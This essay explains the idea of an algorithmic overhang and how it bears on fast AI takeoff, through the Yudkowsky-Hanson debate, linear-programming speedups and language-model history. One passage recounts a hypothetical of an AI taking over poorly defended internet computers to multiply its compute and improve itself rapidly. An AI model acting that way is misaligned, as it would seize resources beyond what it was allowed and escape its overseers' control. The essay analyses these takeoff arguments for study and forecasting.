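# Algorithmic overhang as an argument for fast AI takeoff

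## What is an algorithmic overhang, and how does it differ from a hardware overhang?

An algorithmic overhang is a set of large improvements to AI algorithms that are possible with existing computers and data but that nobody has yet exploited. Some writers call it a software overhang or insight overhang. The idea comes up mostly in the argument that, if such an overhang exists, AI could become far more capable in a short time, before anyone has built a new generation of chips.

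Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and a fast takeoff is one that takes little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post for general readers, gives the usual reason for expecting AI progress to speed up. Programming assistants already do perhaps 1% of the work of building the next AI system. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and one that could do anything a human can would do all of it, working faster than people and in millions of copies.

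A takeoff's speed is separate from whether it is discontinuous. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of AI well above its past trend, and researchers size it by how many years of earlier progress it equals. The French AI safety centre CeSIA points out that a takeoff can be fast and still continuous if the rapid gains follow a predictable curve. It can also be slow and discontinuous.

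Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, so after a tenfold gain, a tenth of the compute gives the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) stresses that gains in algorithms and hardware multiply. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy combines the two in what it calls effective compute, which is software quality times physical compute. In its illustration, one calculation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A laboratory that also had ten times the chips would then have a hundred times the effective compute.

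### Spare machines and unused methods

A hardware overhang exists when more computing power is available than current algorithms can put to good use. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation in which, by the time the software for powerful AI arrives, enough hardware to run many such systems already exists and its owners can turn it over to AI. Many powerful systems will then be running almost as soon as the first one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

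The AI Impacts definition of a hardware overhang concerns how many AI systems there would be. It doesn't specify how capable each one is or whether better algorithms remain undiscovered. An algorithmic overhang concerns those undiscovered or unbuilt algorithms. Whether the two overhangs are distinct depends on which of two often-confused versions of the fast-takeoff argument one has in mind.

The missing-insight version goes like this:

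1. The data, the hardware and the programming skill needed for AI far beyond human ability already exist, or nearly do.
2. What holds AI back is one or a few theoretical ideas that nobody has had yet.
3. Once somebody has them, engineers can quickly turn them into working systems on existing machines.
4. So AI ability will stay below the human level until the discovery and then rise abruptly.

In this version, idle hardware and a missing idea are the same situation. There is surplus hardware because the idea is missing, and the idea is so valuable because the hardware already exists. The blogger lsusr argued roughly this in 2021. *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* considers four possible limits on AI (data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and theory) and concludes that the limit is theory.

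The argument depends on the third premise more than it seems to. lsusr's own forecast allowed up to ten years to get the human brain's learning algorithm running at scale once its mathematics was public, and up to ten more before a startup could afford to run it at a scale beyond the smartest person alive. So someone can believe in the missing idea and still expect a fairly slow takeoff.

The backlog version has different premises:

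1. Many separate improvements to AI algorithms are possible on present hardware, and researchers have not yet found them or have not built them.
2. The main shortage is research labour: there are too few skilled people to find, test and combine the improvements.
3. AI that can do this research would end the shortage, because its owners could run a great many copies.
4. Each improvement makes the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so the next one comes sooner. This is recursive self-improvement.
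5. So AI would use up the store much faster than people could have done, and ability would climb quickly on the same hardware.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly go faster and faster, even if the amount of hardware stayed constant.

The backlog version is the claim that better methods would get more out of each chip, so the backlog could be just as large if every data centre in the world were running at full load. It doesn't require a revolutionary idea either. Open Philanthropy's framework assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging present methods, which rules out the missing-insight version but leaves plenty of room for a backlog. Conversely, there might be one decisive idea and very little to gain after it.

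### A word with several meanings

Writers have used both terms for the same situation. In *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, the first of the two posts, lsusr described hardware running ahead of algorithms, and a reader objected that another writer had just called this a hardware overhang. "One could justify either terminology, but clearly not both," the reader wrote, and suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as an unambiguous name. lsusr accepted the correction. A second reader added that "hardware overhang" was a well-known term more than ten years old, so the title was bound to confuse people.

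The confusion is understandable because people sometimes name an overhang after the thing in surplus and sometimes after the thing whose arrival would release it. A comment on the AI Impacts blog uses "overhang" in yet another sense, to mean that training a model takes so much more compute than running it that whoever has the trained model can immediately run many copies. The commenter thought this sense had become less common. It is closest to a hardware overhang because it also implies a sudden abundance of systems.

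"Overhang" can also mean abilities that trained models already have but users have not drawn out. In March 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote of GPT-4's "capability overhang", meaning that not even OpenAI knew the full extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. In a 2025 exchange under the post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one commenter guessed that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers had since used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to bring out much of what was easy to reach. The commenter thought that using far more compute on each answer might give today's models the abilities of those 6 to 12 months ahead, but that this would be impractically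 expensive. The reply was that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that people consistently underestimate it. Neither side had a measurement, but another participant proposed a sensible test, which is whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people got the most out of them. This kind of overhang can be drawn on by using existing models better, whereas an algorithmic overhang is a reserve of better ways to build and run models.

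### Why a large store is not yet a jump

Suppose that a 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is possible on present hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places AI models on a single scale of ability, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and estimates how far ability rises with training compute. On its central estimate, the full 1,000-fold gain would raise the ability of a developer's models by about 1.2 points on the same chips, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is rough and assumes that the pattern holds well beyond the models studied.

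How long would it take to realise the gain? Ho and colleagues put recent algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with a range so wide that it runs from no progress to fiftyfold. At sixfold a year, *t* years of work multiply efficiency by 6 to the power *t*, and this reaches 1,000 when

*t* = ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years.

At the usual pace of progress, an algorithmic overhang of this size would take about four years to use up, so a critic of fast takeoff can accept that it exists without weakening their argument.

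A jump requires something else, such as a change in the rate of progress. If research ran ten times faster, the same 1,000-fold gain would take about 4.6 months, which is what the backlog version predicts once AI does the research. The curve would be very steep, but no single step would have to break the trend. The calculation assumes that the last tenfold gain is no harder to find than the first, which is optimistic.

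Much of the available gain could also arrive at once, as in the missing-insight version. If one idea brought a 100-fold gain, that would be a discontinuity equal to about 2.6 years of progress at the sixfold pace. The remaining tenfold gain would take about another 15 months of ordinary work.

### The 43-million-fold planning problem

The most commonly quoted figure for the size of algorithmic gains comes from outside AI, though it now appears in discussions of AI overhangs. In 2010, a report by the US president's science and technology advisers cited an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. It concerned linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums of the quantities to be chosen. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, roughly 43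 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

These figures hold up, within limits. They evidently come from a measurement in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a set of slides by Robert Bixby of the software company Gurobi. In November 2002 Bixby ran the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial program for such problems, on a planning model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. It took 29.8 days. On the same kind of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. The figure of 82 years looks like a calculation, since a run of 29.8 days would take almost exactly that long on a computer a thousand times slower.

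The famous figure also came from a single problem, one with an unusually large gain. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reported an average algorithmic gain of about 3,300-fold across a set of test problems between 1988 and 2004, compared with 1,600-fold for machines. That algorithmic gain is still remarkable, but it is about a thirteenth of the famous figure.

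The best-known case of algorithmic progress, a 43,000-fold gain, took 15 years. That works out to a doubling every year, well below the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for AI, so AI developers now seem to make faster progress in their ordinary work. Although the case is good evidence that many algorithmic improvements can be available at once, it does little to show that anyone can make them quickly.

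In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work, people in the field generally felt that linear-programming software had fully matured. The 3,300-fold gain came after that, so specialists had badly misjudged how much was left to find. Progress later slowed. By Bixby's account, the standard algorithms hardly improved after 2004, and Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found only a ninefold algorithmic gain over those two decades, while hardware became about 20 times faster. This history is a reason to be wary of confident claims that AI has either many or few algorithmic improvements left to find.

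Bixby's history contains one case of a backlog of ideas being put to use all at once. It happened in mixed-integer programming, a harder form of linear programming in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Mathematicians had been publishing ideas for solving such problems for about thirty years, but commercial programs used almost none of them. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX tried to include as many as they could in one release, and the program became more than ten times faster. That is about four years of progress at the average pace Bixby gives for the period since 1991, which is 1.8-fold a year. Bixby thought that leading researchers, if asked beforehand, would have called the result impossible.

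A backlog of published ideas can therefore produce a discontinuity without any new theory. But the CPLEX developers already knew what to build, whereas much of the overhang in the fast-takeoff argument consists of improvements that nobody has found. Those improvements require further research before anyone can use them.

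## How did Yudkowsky and Hanson argue over it?

Both versions of the argument appear in a debate that began in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that an AI able to improve itself could go from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours, which he called FOOM. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, thought this very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a debate they held in person in 2011. According to a summary in the book, Hanson put the odds below 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky put them above 10%.

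### The unused resources in "Hard Takeoff"

Yudkowsky's post "Hard Takeoff" (2008) bears most directly on overhangs. He thought recursive self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a fast takeoff, and he compared it to reinvesting the interest from a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings after time *t* are *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the total grows as *e* to the power *mt*. Yudkowsky argued that when an AI's improvements feed back into the system making them, the process should either stall or accelerate rapidly, and that it would take an unlikely coincidence for it to advance at a pace people could follow.

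The bond's equation gives exponential growth for any positive *m*, but that growth can be arbitrarily slow if *m* is small, so the bond doesn't establish a runaway. That would require each gain in ability to raise the rate of improvement more than proportionally, and whether AI research works that way is an empirical question. One reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff when he admitted that he couldn't predict the growth curve. Yudkowsky replied that people could keep up with only a tiny part of the range of possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside that part. But as another comment pointed out, human programmers do all the early work on an AI, so its progress is tied to human speeds at the start.

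Recursion was only part of his case. He also listed resources that an improving AI might suddenly be able to use.

Yudkowsky argued that more computing power could greatly speed up an AI's self-improvement. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to make the improvements it has already worked out. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or its owners rented a bigger cluster, it could have 10,000 times the computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that this might make it only ten times faster, but that would still cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement to its code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. The gain depends on starting with a good enough algorithm, so he did not fear Cyc, an AI project built on a huge database of hand-written facts, even if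 it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

Another was serial speed, the number of steps a machine can take in sequence each second. Processors of the time could take about two billion, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallel activity only compensates for slow neurons, so a medium-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. This was a guess about neuroscience, and one reader objected that the brain's parallel processing does more than compensate for slow neurons.

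Yudkowsky argued more broadly that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that people owned "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking". He thought getting AI right could therefore produce a huge, discontinuous jolt. This is the missing-insight version of the overhang argument. He added briefly that humans also fail to use their experimental data efficiently. If so, an AI might make discoveries from existing results without waiting for new experiments.

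Yudkowsky treated insight as a separate source of discontinuity. He expected a jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, which he thought would happen at around human level. His test was whether the AI could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. This argument is close to the backlog version, because the jump comes from a new kind of researcher starting work and doesn't require humans to have overlooked one decisive idea. The post therefore contains both versions.

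### Better computer science than its makers'

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) spelled out a premise that the earlier post had mostly taken for granted, that an AI could make major gains by doing better computer science than its builders, on processors it already had or could quickly rent. He expected it to prefer this to building chip factories because quick returns compound. In his example, an investment that multiplies a stake by 100 in a year is far worse than one that adds 0.1% every hour, which comes to about 6,300-fold in a year if reinvested hourly. The example assumes that the hourly improvements continue, and Yudkowsky accepted that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling.

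Why think the ceiling is high? His main ground was that human thinking is far from optimal:

- Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although by his rough estimate the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.
- The chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of that estimate.
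- Human brains evolved largely to outwit other humans, and there is no known reason why better designs should become much harder to find just above the human level.
- Evolution reached human intelligence by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky saw no sign in the fossil record that each step took much longer than the one before.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about civilisation as a whole. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity really applies to the relevant problems. In his view, this was only part of the 10<sup>26</sup> or so operations a second that seven billion brains might seem to provide, a total no AI project could match. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are spend years learning what others already know and can share their thoughts only through speech and writing.

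All this is good evidence that better algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that the first capable AI could find them quickly. Computer chess, for example, improved over decades, and Hanson cited estimates that hardware accounted for about half of the progress.

The evolutionary argument also has a gap, which Yudkowsky discussed at length. Humans may have pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge. If that was a one-time gain, there may be no comparable gain above the human level. Yudkowsky doubted that all such gains were in the past, but he conceded that growth records can't settle the question.

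Yudkowsky thought that the great increase in the number of scientists had barely sped up real progress. This could be because discoveries have to build on each other in sequence, in which case a million AI researchers would run into the same limit. He preferred to blame human institutions and poor communication, though he admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field. The backlog version of the argument depends on his being at least partly right about the cause.

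### Thousands of modules and many small steps

Hanson, by contrast, used "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He thought people have this ability because their brains contain many modules that evolution has honed. Computers also work by combining modules, and a program that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good ones. A much better program would then need thousands of better modules, so a programmer could not improve the whole by working on one part.

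Hanson's historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. He set up this loop of self-improvement with his own team, which by 1968 could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart also knew a great deal about what later software would look like. Yet the tools didn't make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, since better tools left the brains of the people using them unchanged.

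In 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about architecture, meaning a thinking system's general design, and content, meaning the knowledge, routines and strategies inside it. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to build an AI, each on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson objected that a lone AI would need a series of powerful architectural advantages to overtake everyone else, and Yudkowsky replied that one or two seemed enough. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Planners could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value lies in the people and activities it already has.

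Yudkowsky's strongest example was the chimpanzee, which has much the same brain areas as a human but never becomes a scientist. Hanson again attributed the difference to culture, which he thought brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Because they had only one case, neither could refute the other.

Hanson also relied on economic research which found that innovations vary in size and that most of their total value comes from the small ones. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes transform one product, but argued that a nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines the work of many teams. Human-level AI would have to be competent at almost every mental task in the economy, so he expected its development to look more like a nation's growth than a product's. He asked anyone who disagreed to compile data on software projects and show that some class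 of AI programs improves in unusually large and general steps.

This is a reasonable default, but it assumes that broad ability has to be built from many separate parts. If one learning method can acquire many different skills, a single improvement to that method would be large and general.

### Do good ideas wait for cheap hardware?

In 2014, after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson wrote that hardware seems to drive most software innovation. In his view, good ideas are available but usually can't be used until hardware is cheap enough to support them. Yudkowsky had described the reverse, in which machines are already fast enough when someone finds the right idea.

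Hanson had made the case more fully in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. Huge companies develop computer hardware, while small groups of specialists develop algorithms, yet the two seemed to have improved at rates within a factor of two of each other. Hanson looked for a common cause. Better hardware might let researchers try more ideas. It might also make practical some known algorithms that have too much overhead for small machines. Either way, progress in algorithms would follow progress in hardware, and huge gains from self-improving algorithms would be less likely.

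Some of Hanson's figures came from a then-unpublished report by Katja Grace, a visiting fellow at MIRI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) found that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they tended to arrive in small steps. Hanson also cited the planning problem with the 43-million-fold speedup. That case was an outlier, but Bixby's averages for algorithms and machines differ by a factor of about two, which fits Hanson's claim even better.

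But similar rates don't show that hardware is the cause. The tenfold improvement in CPLEX in 1998 seems to have depended on developers using published ideas, not on faster machines.

Language models provide examples of both kinds. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a stable scale, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still widely used.

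This difference affects how large an algorithmic overhang could be. If most good ideas resemble multi-query attention, few undiscovered ones would be useful on existing chips at any given time, and AI researchers would soon exhaust them and have to wait for more chips. If most resemble layer normalization, there could be many. In an intermediate case, an improvement would run well on present machines, but researchers would need a great deal of computing power to discover it. The overhang would then be real, but extra researchers couldn't draw on it quickly.

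### One project or the whole world

Hanson's main question for Bostrom was how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. The rest of the world is also trying to improve its software. If better software makes software easier to write, outsiders benefit almost as much as the project does. The project could keep its advances secret, but then it would earn nothing from selling them.

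Hanson made this objection only to the idea of one project outrunning the world, not to fast progress by the world as a whole. In the 2011 debate he called it quite likely that intelligent machines would make the economy grow much faster. His earlier work on brain emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, had suggested that the world economy might double every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years now. Doubling every month would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. So one can accept Hanson's whole argument about competition and still expect a very fast takeoff.

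Hanson did allow for one kind of sudden jump. A brain emulation is useless until it is right, at which point it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap when the last scanning problem was solved, the first group to succeed could run many emulations at once. Hanson called this a "computing cost overhang", though he thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive at that point.

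Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between saying that nobody could cross the gap quickly and saying that many groups would cross it together. The complaint has some merit, since Hanson's point about competitors concerns only who gets ahead, while his points about small innovations and expensive hardware concern the pace of progress everywhere. A believer in an algorithmic overhang has to answer the points about pace.

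Yudkowsky described the conditions that would favour a single winner: few leading projects, secret methods, AI designs too different to share improvements, and a large jump in ability late in the process. A lead of seven days might then be decisive. But he expected a single winner mostly because he thought self-improvement would bring enormous returns. In his most extreme illustration, a simple trick leads to superintelligence within five seconds, and no competitor is likely to find it in the same five seconds. His belief in a single winner therefore follows from his belief in a fast takeoff and adds no support to it.

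### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days on four of Google's specialised chips. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge, but the program played better because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson had also expected AI firms to depend on components from a wide market, but one laboratory had moved ahead with a simple design. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such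 rapid progress. He also accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks, such as programs for sorting lists and linear regression, a standard statistical method. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. He argued that broad ability requires complicated combinations of these tools, in which the details matter more than the architecture. He had never said that all the simple tools had been found. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be better evidence.

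Hanson was right that success at one game is weak evidence of broad ability. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited practice for itself, and few economically important tasks are like that. But the result did show that a better learning method could surpass a large body of human expertise in at least one difficult field. In the discussion that followed, a reader who leaned towards Hanson suggested a fairer test, in which a long period of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would count as evidence for Yudkowsky.

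### Scoring the debate against language models

Large language models have since provided some of that evidence. In 2023 one reader scored the debate's predictions and judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's database of hand-written facts promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first? | AI | Brain emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
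| Would AI projects easily share improvements? | No | Yes, as designs converged | Hanson |
| Did progress require far more computing power? | No, algorithms mattered most | Largely yes | Hanson |
| Was accumulated human knowledge essential? | No | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Most developers adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so one developer's improvement is useful to many others. But commenters pointed out that developers still train most new models from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which supports Hanson on the value of content. But they learn it through a general method, while Hanson had praised Cyc for having people enter knowledge by hand.

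The breadth of language models also fits poorly with Hanson's account of modules. A single network trained mainly to predict text can translate, write programs and answer questions in many fields, without a separate team building a module for each. Yudkowsky later said Hanson's view implied that something like GPT-3 shouldn't exist. The 2023 reviewer couldn't find a clear prediction on this from either man. Still, Hanson estimated in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and progress since then has been far faster than that suggests.

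Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. He had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. By the reviewer's account, the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020, a roughly 65,000-fold increase, and most of the advances depended on it. Yudkowsky's estimate could still be right, since a much better algorithm may exist that nobody has found. But the way AI actually advanced would have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 much more than someone who believed Hanson.

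The sharpest disagreement was over whether progress had come from a few big ideas or many small ones. The reviewer sided with Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A critic answered that the transformer was one simple idea, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using far more compute, plus a lot of engineering to make that scale work. Both descriptions can be true, since the count depends on what qualifies as an idea. The missing-insight version of the argument predicts a sudden leap on unchanged hardware, and neither description fits that prediction.

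Another commenter addressed the question of an overhang more directly by imagining modern AI chips sent back to 2008 and, separately, only the research papers. The commenter thought researchers with the papers would have got pretty far on the hardware of the time. If so, a large algorithmic overhang existed in 2008. The reviewer held that algorithms had achieved approximately nothing without huge amounts of compute. Epoch AI's two examples suggest that some papers would have been more useful in 2008 than others. Researchers could probably have used layer normalization straight away, but they would have had little use for multi-query attention until they could build much larger models.

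## Would one missing idea make AI ability jump?

The missing-insight version of the argument works only if very few ideas are missing, everything else is ready, and engineers can use the complete idea quickly. An incomplete version of the idea must also be of little use, because otherwise developers would build weaker systems first and ability would rise in stages.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how AI could go from below the human level to far above it without stopping in between, if programmers went a long time without finding one key insight but solved everything else. He wrote the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Finding the missing insight would suddenly lower that resistance, whereas in the backlog version the effort and skill grow because AI does the research.

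Someone could say of any unfinished technology that a single missing idea would suddenly make it much better, so people who say this about AI need a reason to think that AI is unusual.

### The brain as evidence

The usual reason for thinking that one missing idea would make AI ability jump is the human brain. In 2021 lsusr guessed that a handful of scientific papers, about as long and complex as Einstein's 1905 papers, could describe the brain's core learning algorithm. lsusr said this was only gut instinct.

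In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes gives most of the credit to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he sees as more or less one learning algorithm running across 100 million similar units. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how those units work, and none has led to a simulation of any practical use.

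The brain proves that a very capable learning algorithm exists, though nobody has written it down. It is less clear whether the algorithm is simple, and even a simple core might take years to develop into a capable system. In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter pointed out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but that it took many years of research to get from there to today's systems. The commenter also thought the brain looked much more complicated than a language model.

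AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews this reasoning as the "one algorithm" argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. If nobody has found the one algorithm yet, finding it might make AI ability jump. If deep learning is already that algorithm, AGI mostly requires gathering enough hardware, which would normally bring steady progress.

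AI Impacts found the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities have been rare. Before changing its view, it wanted strong evidence both that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The cortex is some evidence for the first claim but not for the second.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone should already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that overdue breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are huge. His examples of overdue breakthroughs are wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook something simple for decades, but neither changed the world. Nuclear chain reactions did, but they depended on earlier advances in physics. Byrnes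 replies that progress in AI may depend on a similar advance in understanding.

Byrnes also compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he thinks a simple core of intelligence could be like that. He expects people to find it, using language models only as ordinary research tools. If AI finds the missing idea instead, it will already be speeding up research by then, and the two versions of the overhang argument will be hard to tell apart. Byrnes says he isn't sure this would matter, since his main concern is what happens after the discovery.

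### Is there enough computing power to spare?

Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman on why a late breakthrough would bring a sharper takeoff. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and further growth must wait for more chips. If software is the main obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version.

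The size of this effect depends on how late the idea comes. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the idea comes 20 years after the necessary hardware became affordable, the same money will buy about 1,000 times as much computing power as one system needs, compared with only four times as much if it comes after four years.

Sandberg had some evidence that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but machine intelligence had improved far less. He suspected that AI depended on rare discoveries that had to come in sequence, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

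This was a fair reading in 2010. In 2021, lsusr was still making a similar claim, that more hardware would not bring existing algorithms to the human level. One reader objected that superintelligence might be reached either by running existing algorithms on more hardware or by running better algorithms on existing hardware. Events since then favour the reader's view. Developers have made a great deal of progress with larger and improved versions of the 2021 methods, which would have been impossible if theory had been the only thing holding AI back. They also use nearly all the computing power they can get, so current methods are closer to Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which takeoff starts more gently.

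A different method might need far less compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card, or something like it, could both train and run an AI with human ability and speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at its full speed of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, could do that in about 23 days, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. If someone found such a method, the data centres that companies built for language models would immediately become an enormous hardware overhang, because the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of these systems.

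Ordinary progress at Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly pace would bring the thousandfold reduction in compute in about four years. Byrnes's prediction is strange because he expects far more ability than GPT-4's from that smaller amount. He bases his figure largely on his views about which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists are far from agreeing on those.

### Weaker versions first

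Many AI researchers reject the missing-insight version because they expect slightly weaker AI to come first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI, which will already have transformed the world.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

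The same reasoning applies to spare resources. If extra hardware can make up for a mediocre algorithm, developers will use it before a better algorithm arrives, so there will be less spare hardware when it does. AI Impacts argues that if adding hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, it would be surprising if developers left that until the end.

A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019) used this idea against the hardware overhang argument. Before any AI becomes powerful by using spare hardware, they argued, a slightly earlier one with somewhat worse algorithms or data should have used the same hardware to become somewhat less powerful. Another participant answered that an earlier AI built before the conceptual breakthrough would lack the insight needed to use the hardware well, while one built after it would make the jump itself.

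A missing idea could make AI ability jump if it is all or nothing, but the size of the jump depends on how efficient the first working version is. A project might have 1,000 times the computing power that a polished version of the new method would need to match one person. If the first version needs ten times as much computing power as the polished one, the project can run the equivalent of a hundred people straight away. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the project must use all its computers to match one person, and further progress depends on how fast researchers can improve the algorithm or buy chips.

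The commenter who replied to Byrnes expected something like the second case. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of thought to match top experts, and reducing that amount would take a while. Somebody with a large cluster would have used the new method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

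### Do near misses count?

In a discussion of *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that any powerful AI would have precursors but doubted that they would matter much. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any net power. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program before AlphaGo Zero, which broke the trend in Go performance even though it combined mostly existing techniques.

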